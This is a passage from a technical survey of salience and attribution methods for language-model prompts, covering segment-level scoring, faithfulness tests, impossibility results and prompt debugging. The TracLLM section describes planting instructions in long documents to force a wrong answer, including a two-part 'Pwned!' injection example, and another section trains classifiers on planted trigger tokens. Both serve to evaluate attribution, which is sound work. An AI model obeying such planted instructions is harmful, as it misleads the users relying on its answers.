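The last rule in the table comes from Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*. They apply it to the reasoning that a model writes before answering, and they add a second number to show how far the scores cancel:

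$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\left|\sum_i S_i\right|}{\sum_i |S_i|}$$

This value is 1 when all the tokens have scores with the same sign, and 0.09 for the mixed segment. Wang and colleagues warn against dismissing negative scores as unimportant. The first steps of a solution often have a negative total, but they may set up the problem or explore a wrong approach that later steps correct. In solutions by a 7-billion-parameter model, 30–40% of the segments accounted for 80% of the total strength. The researchers then added segments one at a time and sampled 32 answers after each. Strong segments with mixed signs raised the chance of a correct answer more than the others.

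None of these rules predicts what will happen if the developer deletes the sentence, because the effect of one token may depend on the others. With an ablation method, the developer can group the tokens first and score them as one unit, instead of adding up separate scores. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a city and its state, which a developer might remove together. Grouping still doesn't account for joint effects between separate groups.

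The best segment size also depends on the method. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces an AI agent's output back to earlier turns in the conversation. In tests on 20 conversations, average attention worked better with sentences than with words. A method that repeatedly samples parts of the context worked better with words, and on one benchmark found 28 percentage points more of the true sources. But splitting the context into words required so many more runs that the researchers used sentences for all their main experiments.

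### From sentences to words

MExGen, the framework that Monteiro Paes and colleagues developed, avoids choosing a single segment size. It starts with large segments and divides only the important ones:

1. Split the prompt into sentences, or into paragraphs or documents if it is very long, and score each one by ablation.
2. Rescale the scores to lie between −1 and 1. Select the sentences whose score, ignoring its sign, exceeds a threshold, and keep at most three.
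3. Split the selected sentences into phrases or words, and leave the others whole.
4. Score this mixed set of segments again.

In the experiments on summaries, the threshold was between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the model and the scoring method. For questions about short paragraphs, the researchers divided only the top sentence. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies MExGen in the same way to three open-weight models.

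Starting with larger segments can greatly reduce the number of runs. One version of MExGen, C-LIME, fits a linear model as LIME does, but uses only ten runs per segment and removes at most three segments at once. A prompt with 60 sentences of 20 words would need 12,000 runs if every word were a segment. Starting with sentences takes 600 runs. If C-LIME then divides three sentences into words, the second round has 117 segments and takes 1,170 runs, for a total of 1,770.

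Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, which gives all the tokens in a cluster the same score. They measured how much the output changed as they removed up to 20% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring text. They ranked segments by score per token so that long sentences had no automatic advantage. MExGen's C-LIME variant did better in all five combinations of model and dataset, though its lead ranged from large (14.7 against 10.7) to small (31.7 against 30.7).

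If one phrase in a sentence pushes strongly towards the answer and another pushes equally strongly against it, removing the whole sentence in the first round may change little. MExGen would then leave that sentence whole in the second round, and the developer would not see the effect of either phrase. Some readers may also prefer less detail. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 56% preferred the mixed maps and 44% preferred sentences alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

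### Groups drawn by the user

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets the developer choose how to group tokens. It offers words, sentences and paragraphs as starting points, and the developer can then make any phrase a separate group. To estimate Shapley values, CafGa removes groups from the prompt, collects ten replies from the model to each altered prompt, and counts how many meet a condition the developer has set, such as containing the word "no". This works with closed models that return only text.

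In one example, GPT-4o-mini was asked whether to recommend a restaurant that served only steak tartare to a customer who didn't eat raw meat. It correctly answered no. A sentence-level map highlighted the two relevant sentences, but the user wanted to know whether the model had picked up that tartare was the only dish. The user then put phrases such as "signature and only dish" into their own groups, and these received high scores in the new map. CafGa's measure of fidelity, which tracks how the answer changes as the top-scoring groups are removed or restored, rose from 0.77 to 0.96. Boyle and colleagues concede that this measure is somewhat circular, because it removes text to test a method that itself works by removing text.

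The evaluation of CafGa had two stages. In the first, ten people used it to make maps for five kinds of task, including finding errors in prompts. Six had machine-learning experience and four didn't, and none had worked with salience maps before. On a scale from 1 to 7, the experienced users gave the tool 5.0 for ease of use and the novices gave it 3.0. Both groups found it helpful for understanding the model, with averages of 5.8 and 6.3.

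In the second stage, four other people with machine-learning experience chose the most helpful map in each of ten sets of three. They chose CafGa's map 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. CafGa's share was highest, at 75%, for questions that required combining several facts. On faulty prompts, the task closest to prompt debugging, they chose CafGa's map half the time and PartitionSHAP's the other half. These percentages are very uncertain because there were only four judges, and they measure how helpful people found the maps, not how faithful the maps were.

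### Doing without tokens

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) argue that attribution should not use tokens at all, because a token is ambiguous on its own while a sentence expresses a complete thought. Their system, ESCI, scores only sentences and is intended for closed models that return only text.

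ESCI consists of two small networks. The first is trained on a closed model's prompts and replies, and learns which sentences belong together by distinguishing real pairs from mismatched ones. The second learns to select a few prompt sentences so that they fit a chosen reply sentence well and the rest fit it poorly. After training, ESCI can explain a reply without running the closed model again. Training takes about 20,000 runs, while a sentence-level version of LIME used 1,000 runs per prompt, so ESCI needs fewer runs in total after about 20 prompts.

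To test the selections, Rezaee and colleagues had models write biographies from lists of facts. They ran each model again, once with only the selected facts and once with only the others, and measured how well each new biography supported the original sentence. The table shows the difference between the two results, which should be large and positive.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
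| ESCI | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Sentence-level LIME, using only text | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Matching words between facts and reply | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Random selection | −0.24 | −0.28 |

ESCI came close to LIME while using much less compute per prompt. But when the researchers measured the log-probability of the original sentence instead, simple word matching scored 0.73 on Llama and ESCI only 0.12. The task involves copying facts, which favours word matching, but such a large gap suggests that ESCI often missed the fact the model had used. ESCI also never tests how the closed model responds to changes in the prompt being explained. Its scores reflect which sentences usually go together, so they could be wrong for an unusual error, the kind a developer most needs to trace.

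Sentences are also too coarse for some faults. In the shop prompt, "nine" and "ten" are in the same sentence, so a sentence-level map would highlight the opening hours whichever time the model gave. Only a finer map could show that the model had relied on the weekday time.

### How readers misjudge the colours

Even if every score is right, a reader may misjudge the colours. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from reviews, with each word shaded in red. The participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so a word's colour was the only valid basis for its rating. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to about 7,400 ratings to see what else affected them.

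They repeated the study in German with 25 people and a fact-checking task, and again in English with 60 people and real Integrated Gradients scores. In the table, a larger F statistic means stronger evidence of an effect in the first study, but it does not show how many points the ratings changed by.

| Factor | Effect on ratings in the first study | F | German study | Real scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
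| Colour strength | rose with stronger colour | 728.9 | yes | yes |
| Word length | rose up to about eight letters, then fell | 4.2 | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | fell in longer sentences | 1.8 | yes | no |
| Sentences already seen | rose during the session | 2.1 | yes | no |

Readers mostly followed the colours, but other factors distorted their ratings to a lesser extent. Longer words probably seemed more important because their coloured area is larger. Ratings may have risen during the session because participants started cautiously, leaving room for stronger colours later. In the first study, participants also rated emotionally charged words higher, apparently confusing what influenced the model with what would have mattered to them.

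The colours of neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) analysed how 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw real scores rated the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences. With random colours, a word's rating moved towards the colour of the word on its left if the two formed a phrase, so a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important. If the neighbours were unrelated, the rating moved away from the neighbour's colour, so a pale word looked even less important beside a dark one.

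These effects were much weaker than that of the word's own colour, with F statistics of 0.5 to 1.5 compared with 581. They also changed with real scores, where the word on the right had the main influence within a phrase. The study confirmed the effects of word length and repeated exposure, but found no effect of sentence length with random colours.

Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections in their third study. The first replaced the colours with bars of equal width above the words, each with a fixed top and bottom, which removed the effect of word length. The second used the statistical model from the first study to predict which words readers would overrate or underrate, and lightened or darkened those words to compensate. This removed the effect of repeated exposure but introduced a new distortion related to word length that was just as bad. Neither correction removed most of the other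 effects, including the tendency to judge a word by its rank within the sentence.

The participants in both papers were all lay readers, and the sentences in the English review studies had at most 11 tokens. Developers looking for a fault in a long prompt may read the colours differently, so Schuff and colleagues advise testing a display on the people who will use it. Since colour strength had by far the largest effect, the distortions probably matter most when two words have similar scores, and a developer can settle those cases by checking the numerical scores.

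### Colour scales and hidden signs

The numbers also help because software usually rescales the scores before it colours the text. LXT, a library for layer-wise relevance propagation, normalises them to between −1 and 1, and Sequence Salience adjusts its colours when the user changes the segment size. If the software divides every score by the largest, the top segment always gets the strongest colour, however small its score. Suppose an instruction scores 0.8, and after an edit to the prompt it scores 0.08 but still ranks first. It has the same colour on both maps, so the developer might conclude that the edit had no effect. To compare two prompts, the developer needs to use the same scale for both. Jacovi and colleagues did this for their real scores by dividing them all by 0.405, the largest value in the whole dataset.

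How negative scores are treated can change the diagnosis. The Learning Interpretability Tool uses different colour scales for unsigned scores, such as the gradient norm, and signed ones. Other displays may show absolute values or drop the negative scores. To compare other methods with ESCI, Rezaee and colleagues summed the token scores in each sentence and kept only sentences with a positive total.

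In the shop example, the contrastive scores for "nine" over "ten" were +3.1 for "nine", +0.8 for "weekdays", −2.1 for "ten" and −0.7 for "Sundays". The sentence with the opening hours therefore has a sum of +1.1 and an absolute sum of 6.7. A map of absolute values would colour "ten" strongly, and a developer might mistake it for a cause of the error and delete the word that most favoured the right answer. A map of positive scores alone would leave "ten" uncoloured and hide the influence of the Sunday hours, which was weaker than that of the weekday hours.

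## Faithfulness: do the highlighted tokens matter to the model?

Two salience methods can colour the same text very differently. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert et al., 2021) shows four maps of one film review for the same BERT classifier. The name "eastwood" gets the highest score from the gradient norm, the lowest from gradient times input and LIME, and a middling one from Integrated Gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier linked certain names to good or bad reviews couldn't tell from these maps whether the example supported that suspicion.

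Some disagreement between methods is legitimate because they measure different kinds of influence. But a developer deciding what to fix needs to know which salience map to trust, and the most convincing map may not be the right one. Faithfulness is how well the scores reflect what influenced the model, while plausibility is how convincing they look to a person.

A salience map can easily be plausible and wrong. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that sentiment classifiers had learned to look for ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignored the rest of the review. If a map for such a classifier highlights "dull" and "wooden acting" in a review that ends with "3 out of 10", it looks right because a person would rely on the same words, but it misses the rating the classifier relied on. A map that highlighted only the rating would look odd but be faithful. Developers are often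 looking for this kind of unexpected influence when they debug.

So comparing a method's scores with the words that people marked as important, as in the tests of LIME-LLM, can't establish faithfulness. To test faithfulness, researchers change the input and see how the output changes, or plant an influence in advance and check whether the method finds it.

### Removing and restoring tokens

Most faithfulness tests are versions of these four:

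- Deletion removes tokens one after another, starting with the highest score, and tracks how fast the attributed quantity falls.
- Insertion starts from an empty or masked input, restores the tokens in the same order and tracks how fast the quantity recovers.
- Comprehensiveness removes a fixed share of the top tokens all at once and measures the drop.
- Sufficiency keeps only those top tokens and measures how much is lost.

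Let $T$ be the set of top tokens and let $v(K)$, as before, be the attributed quantity when the model receives only the tokens in $K$. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = v(N) - v(N \setminus T), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = v(N) - v(T)$$

A good map has high comprehensiveness and, in this form, sufficiency close to zero. Some papers rescale sufficiency so that higher is better.

The broken-text objection applies to all four tests, because they assume that the model's response to damaged text shows how it used the intact text. Deletion and comprehensiveness also assume that nothing left in the prompt can replace what the researcher removed. Insertion and sufficiency also assume that the top tokens can work without the rest. The repeated French instruction and the two timetable lines from the section on removal show what happens when these assumptions fail.

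| Case | Full prompt | Top segment removed | Both removed | Top segment only | Both only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated instruction | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Two timetable lines | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Suppose a map correctly ranks the two relevant segments highest in each case, but a researcher tests only the top one. For the French instruction, the map looks useless because its comprehensiveness is 0, even though its sufficiency is perfect. For the timetable, it gets the best possible comprehensiveness score but the worst possible sufficiency score. Testing both segments together would give the map the best possible score on both measures in both cases, but a researcher rarely knows how many segments need to be tested together.

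A model can also make up for deleted text with what it learned in training. Rezaee and colleagues found that comprehensiveness stayed limited for every method in their biography tests, because a model can write plausible text about a person from memory. A low score may therefore reflect the model's memory rather than a fault in the salience map.

A test must also use the same settings as the map. Nguyen's rule is to change only the tokens that were eligible for a score, keep everything else fixed, and measure the same quantity that the map explains. If a map scores only the prompt, a test that also deletes words from the generated prefix isn't a valid check of that map.

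Even with a single test, the best method can change from one model to the next. In the deletion-type test that Liu and colleagues ran on six open-weight models, every method beat random removal. But on the smallest Gemma model and a dataset of long passages, removing the top tokens lowered the log-probability by 0.69 with Integrated Gradients and by 1.56 with gradient times input. On the larger Gemma model and a translation dataset, Integrated Gradients produced the larger drop, 1.34 compared with 1.17 for gradient times input.

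### Planted shortcuts in classifiers

Researchers can get a firmer answer by training a model so that they know in advance what it relies on. Bastings and colleagues did this for text classifiers:

1. They chose a simple rule, for example that the made-up token "#0" means a negative review and "#1" a positive one.
2. They copied some real reviews, inserted these tokens at random positions, and labelled the copies by the rule, whatever the review said.
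3. They trained one classifier on the real reviews and the altered copies, and another on the real reviews alone.
4. They tested both on new reviews in which only the rule gave the right label. The first classifier got at least 99.7% right and the second got 50%, no better than chance, so the first must have been using the planted tokens.
5. They computed maps for the first classifier and counted how many of the top-ranked tokens were planted ones.

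Two harder rules each used a pair of tokens. In one, "#0" and "#1" counted only if a third special token was also present. In the other, the label depended on which of the two came first. The table gives results for long film reviews, showing the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text word by word.

| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
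|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

On BERT, the gradient norm was clearly the best method, with a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and rule. On the LSTM, it found only about half the tokens of the two-token rules. All four methods were perfect on the LSTM with a single planted token, but that result was a poor predictor of their performance on the harder rules.

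The settings mattered as much as the method. For Integrated Gradients on BERT, with one planted token in short reviews, precision was 0.29 with a baseline of zeros and 0.71 with a mask-token baseline. A padding-token baseline did better, at 0.79, but fell to 0.14 on the ordered pair, while the mask-token baseline stayed at 0.71. Using ten times as many steps changed little.

These rankings are now mostly of historical interest because the classifiers chose between two labels and the planted tokens were strings that never occur in real reviews. The check on the model is still the most useful step. Before anyone judges a salience map by the planted tokens, it shows that those tokens determine the output.

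### Planted text in prompts

A generative model can learn a rule from examples in its prompt, so researchers can put the decisive evidence there. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts in which most examples fit two rules and a single example decides between them. In one task, "aa" becomes "aaaa", "hh" becomes "hhhh" and "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", and the model has to say what "i" becomes. The first two examples fit both "add two letters" and "double the letters". Only the third rules out doubling, so the answer is "iii" rather than "ii". If the model answers correctly, a faithful salience map should give the third example a high score.

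The researchers tested six open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on five such tasks and on a simple lookup task, with 10, 50 or 100 examples in each prompt. They trained the models on each task, then excluded any question a model got wrong. Erasing one example at a time generally worked best, though Ye and colleagues point out that the design makes this likely, because nobody can solve the task without the decisive example. The gradient norm often beat Integrated Gradients and attention weights. But no method worked reliably across tasks and models, and some often failed even on the lookup task. Gradient-based methods tended to do worse on larger models, while asking the model which example had been decisive worked better on them.

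*TracLLM* (2025) describes a test closer to debugging a long prompt. The researchers took stories, meeting transcripts and collections of Wikipedia paragraphs, typically more than 10,000 words long, and inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer to the user's question. Each document contained the instruction five times, at random positions. They split the documents into 100-word passages and used each method to find the passages with planted text. The table gives the share of selected passages that contained planted text, for Llama-3.1-8B.

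| Method | Wikipedia | Stories | Meetings | Seconds per Wikipedia prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 192 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 456 |
| ContextCite, 500 removals | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 411 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 404 |

TracLLM scores large groups of passages, keeps the best groups, cuts them in half and repeats until single passages remain. Its results were excellent, but a simpler method matched them in about a hundredth of the time by giving the model one passage at a time and measuring how probable the wrong answer is. This works here because any one copy of the instruction is enough to produce the wrong answer. It would fail if the attack needed two passages, for example one that gives Bob's favourite phrase as "Pwned!" and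 another that tells the model to output Bob's favourite phrase.

The gradient did little better than picking passages at random, which would score around 0.05 on a Wikipedia prompt of about 112 passages. Gradient-based methods had done best on BERT in 2021. Leave-one-out also did badly, although erasing one example at a time had been the best method for Ye and colleagues. Its results differed because Ye and colleagues planted one example that nothing else could replace, whereas each instruction in *TracLLM* had four copies. Developers who choose a method from published tests should therefore check how the evidence was planted and whether their own prompts are likely to contain repetition.

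Knowing where the answer appears in a prompt does not establish which words the model used. In the test by Pramanik and colleagues that joins a story to a science text, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking marked the words that support the answer. One question asks where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place. Most language models could answer that without reading the passage, and the researchers describe no check that their models depended on it. A high score on this test may therefore partly reflect plausibility.

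### Soft tests and the number of words kept

Ordinary prompts don't contain planted evidence, so researchers have kept trying to improve the removal tests. In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed a test for generative models that uses all the scores instead of selecting a fixed share of top tokens. Each score $s_i$ must be between 0 and 1. The sufficiency version keeps each token's embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise replaces it with zeros, while the comprehensiveness version replaces it with zeros with probability $s_i$.

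The software then compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the change, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. If $D_0$ is the distance when every embedding is zero, the results are

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

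Higher is better for both. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this test. The expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores, so a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, and the model's output changes less. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews. Value Zeroing blanks out one token at a time inside the model. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with a measure of attention.

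| Method | Average words kept | Original soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat every established method in the table only because they kept about four times as many words as the gradient methods. This makes published comparisons that use the original metrics hard to trust, including the main tests of HETA by Pramanik and colleagues. The size of HETA's scores could explain part of its large lead in those tests.

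Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, $\pi$. The software raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose a method gives four words the scores 0.64, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, so the test keeps 0.7 words on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores become 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The test now keeps 1.2 words on average, so $\pi$ is 0.3, and the ranking hasn't changed. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve. In the comprehensiveness version, $\pi$ is the expected share of words removed.

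They compared nine sets of scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using three classification datasets and two that require longer replies. The table gives the averages over the five datasets. DeepLIFT is related to gradient times input, and ReAGent replaces words with the help of a second language model.

| Method | Sufficiency, Llama | Sufficiency, Mistral | Comprehensiveness, Llama | Comprehensiveness, Mistral |
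|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 |
| Plain gradient | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.490 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.887 | 0.517 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.766 | 0.516 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.761 | 0.502 |
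| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |

On sufficiency, every method now beats random scores, but none is clearly best. The top five methods on Llama score within 0.01 of one another, and only gradient times input ranks in the top three on both models.

Grad-ELLM has the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead is less solid than the averages suggest. On Llama, the lead depends on one dataset, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. Scores on BoolQ reach 2.4 because removing some words can change the output more than blanking out everything does. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, behind attention and Value Zeroing at 0.57. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan also set the number of model layers Grad-ELLM uses to whichever value scored best on these same metrics, while the other methods mostly ran with default settings.

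Several methods did no better than random scores on comprehensiveness, and on short film reviews with Mistral, random scores did best. Results were also mixed on a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, where attention had the best sufficiency and Grad-ELLM had the best comprehensiveness. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient times input all did worse than random scores on comprehensiveness on that model.

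Huang and Chan also found that the advantage over random scores appeared mainly when $\pi$ was above 0.5, which the averages don't show. For short film reviews on Llama, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when the test kept between 50% and 65% of the words, and some beat them on comprehensiveness once it removed 60% or more. They don't know why. The model may need many ordinary words around the important ones to do the task, or the methods may put the top words in the wrong order. The second explanation would be worse for developers, who usually look at only the few brightest words.

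Older tests in the same paper gave more encouraging results. When Huang and Chan deleted whole tokens in order of their scores and counted how often the classifier's answer flipped, every method beat random scores on average on Llama. Value Zeroing came first, just ahead of a version of Grad-ELLM that uses the model's original attention weights. In the insertion test, DeepLIFT came first. These tests depend only on the ranking, so the average size of the scores can't distort them, but they run the model on damaged text. The corrected soft tests have a similar problem, since a prompt with some embeddings set to zero is also unlike anything a user could type.

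### When complete scores don't predict an edit

Nguyen's results on OLMoE show that Integrated Gradients scores can do well in removal tests even when the method's mathematical guarantee of completeness doesn't hold. Nguyen changed 12 positions per target and compared each ranking with five random ones. The Integrated Gradients ranking beat random orderings on 78% of targets under insertion and 91% under deletion. Beating a random order is a weak test, though, and the ranking failed it on more than a fifth of the targets under insertion.

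Conversely, scores can satisfy completeness exactly and still be useless for a particular question, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024). Take a model with one input, a baseline of 0 and a real input of 1, and compare three possible functions.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Complete score | Output at 1.1 |
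|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x) = x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| $h(x) = \max(x, 0.5)$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Completeness forces $f$ and $g$ to have the same score, because both rise from 0 to 1. But at $x = 1$ the slope of $f$ is +1 and the slope of $g$ is −1, so a small increase in the input raises $f$ and lowers $g$. $f$ and $h$ behave identically around $x = 1$ but have different scores, because they differ near the baseline. The score depends on how the function behaves all the way from the baseline to the input, while the question was only about its behavior near the input.

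The theorem generalises this example. Suppose someone uses a score to decide between two claims about a model, for instance that raising an input raises the output or that it lowers it. Let the specificity be the probability of a correct decision when the first claim is true, and the sensitivity the same probability when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

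Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always giving the same answer achieves 1 + 0, so no way of reading the score is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The result holds under these conditions:

- The method is complete. It is also linear, which here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values meet both conditions.
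- The question concerns changes close to the real input, and the baseline lies outside that range.
- The model could be any member of a family flexible enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks are.

The proof reshapes the model's function outside the range in question to produce the desired score, leaving the function inside the range unchanged. Two models that respond in opposite ways to the same change can therefore always receive the same score.

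Such a map can still be right, but the score alone, without further knowledge of the model, can't guarantee a correct prediction. Trained models might behave better than the worst cases in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested how well each method predicted whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output responded to that input at all. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values were close to guessing in nearly all cases. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. None of the experiments used text.

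For prompts, the theorem mainly undermines predictions about rewording. If the developer of the shop assistant changes "nine" to "9 a.m.", the new embedding is neither the baseline nor a tiny step from the old one, so a positive score for "nine" doesn't establish what the change will do. The proof assumes inputs that vary continuously, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that it extends to inputs with more than a few possible values. That seems to include a place in a sentence that many different words could fill. The result doesn't cover keeping or deleting a sentence, which is a choice between only two values, but complete scores can misstate the effect of deletion too, as they did for the repeated French instruction.

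Two cases fall outside the theorem, but neither helps much. Nguyen points out that the theorem doesn't cover Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, because the scores there aren't complete, but that doesn't guarantee anything about the scores. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients either. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that plain gradients can be used to answer questions about sufficiently small changes, but a developer can't make a change that small to a word.

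*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a proof that when inputs carry much the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof starts from the fact that equally good models can rely on different inputs. This is another reason for caution when a developer computes a salience map on a small open-weight model and applies it to a larger one.

In response to their theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then testing the model on it directly. This always works in principle, but it can take many runs. For a model whose output can't change too abruptly, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check, for ten inputs, whether a 5% change moves the output by more than 1%, and to catch over 90% of the cases where it does. A developer who already has an edit in mind can answer a much easier question by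 running the edited prompt a few times.

For prompt debugging, a salience map only has to suggest which edit to try first. A suitable test would count how many edits the developer has to try before one corrects the answer, and compare that with trying them in random order. A developer can also adapt the method of Bastings and colleagues by planting a known fault in a prompt, such as a wrong Sunday time in a sample answer. If the assistant starts to repeat the wrong time, and stops when the developer removes it, the developer knows that the map should highlight that time. A method that passes has been shown to work for that model and that kind of fault, but the results on BERT and Llama suggest that it would need a new test for another model or kind of fault.

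## Using salience to diagnose prompts and failures

A developer can use even an imperfect salience map to decide where to look first. Tenney and colleagues built Sequence Salience for this purpose. They acknowledge that most salience methods don't causally predict what a model will do, but consider them useful for guessing what is likely to influence its output. The developer then has to test the guess by changing the prompt.

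In Sequence Salience, the work goes round in a loop:

1. Run the prompt and select the part of the reply that is wrong.
2. Choose a segment size and compute the map.
3. Read the brightest segments and the text around them.
4. Form a hypothesis about what misled the model.
5. Edit the prompt. The tool runs the model again and computes a new map.
6. Check whether the new reply is right, and repeat if it isn't.

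The developer can also enter the reply the model should have written and compute a salience map for it. This helps investigate what would make the model write that reply, rather than why it wrote the original one. In the shop example, a developer could enter "It opens at ten" and see whether the Sunday hours support it.

### The restaurant prompt

Google's main example is a prompt for an app that recommends dishes. The prompt starts with an instruction to analyse a menu item, followed by three worked examples. Each example lists what a customer likes and dislikes, names a dish, and gives a one-line analysis and a recommendation. The developer then adds a customer who likes cheese and can't eat eggs, and asks about Quiche Lorraine. Gemma 2B, a small open-weight model, correctly writes that the tart contains cheese and eggs, but its recommendation is "You might not like it, but it's worth trying."

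The developer selects the model's recommendation and colours each sentence of the prompt by its salience. According to the Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial, the instruction at the top has the strongest influence, followed by the analysis lines of the examples. The brightest analysis line is about onion soup, for a customer who dislikes onions: "it has cooked onions in it, which you don't like". That line is correct, but the next one mistakenly recommends the soup with "You have to try it". Someone had copied that recommendation from another example and forgotten to change it.

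The salience map helped the developer find the right example, but the most salient line in that example contained no error. To find the mistake, the developer had to read further and notice that the recommendation contradicted the analysis.

Google then changed the recommendation for the soup to "Avoid" and ran the prompt again. The model now wrote "Avoid" for the quiche too, but the map looked largely the same. The map used the gradient norm, which measures sensitivity, and a model can be as sensitive to a correct example as to a faulty one. A developer who expected the colours to change would have wrongly concluded that the edit had failed.

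The edit also changed the model's analysis to "This dish contains eggs and cheese, which you don't like", although the customer likes cheese and can't eat eggs. Because the analysis is in the model's context when it generates the recommendation, the correction may have worked partly by changing the analysis. To test this, the developer could combine the corrected prompt with the old analysis and have the model generate only the recommendation.

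### Two cases where the map changed and the answer didn't

To fix the analysis, Google added two principles below the instruction, one to keep the analysis brief and a second to say clearly whether the dish suits someone with the stated dietary restriction. The model then wrote that the dish contains eggs, "which you can't eat", and called it "Not suitable for you". On the salience map, the second principle and the model's own analysis influenced the recommendation strongly and about equally.

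Google says this gives more confidence that the model produced the output for the right reason. Deleting the second principle and rerunning the prompt would be a more direct check, because the first principle alone might have changed the wording.

The tutorial also moved the principles below the examples. The salience map changed dramatically, with influence now spread over all the analysis lines and the relevant principle. The recommendation was a little shorter but meant much the same.

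The third case is a school arithmetic problem about a snack booth. The prompt already includes the calculations of the booth's five-day income ($1,000) and costs ($105), so the model only has to subtract. Gemma 2B set up the subtraction correctly but answered $995 instead of $895. On the salience map, influence was spread almost evenly across the two amounts and the earlier answers in the prompt. The map for the correct answer looked quite similar, so neither map could show why the model chose the wrong answer. A contrastive target would have addressed that question directly.

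The dataset annotates each calculation for an external calculator, and the developer suspected that these annotations were confusing the model. Without them, salience was much more concentrated on the two amounts and the lines they came from, but the answer was still wrong. The 7-billion-parameter version of Gemma also got it wrong, and its salience map was similar. Tenney and colleagues suggest that a model like this may need a calculator.

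| Edit | Salience map | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the onion soup example | largely the same | corrected |
| Move the principles after the examples | very different | much the same |
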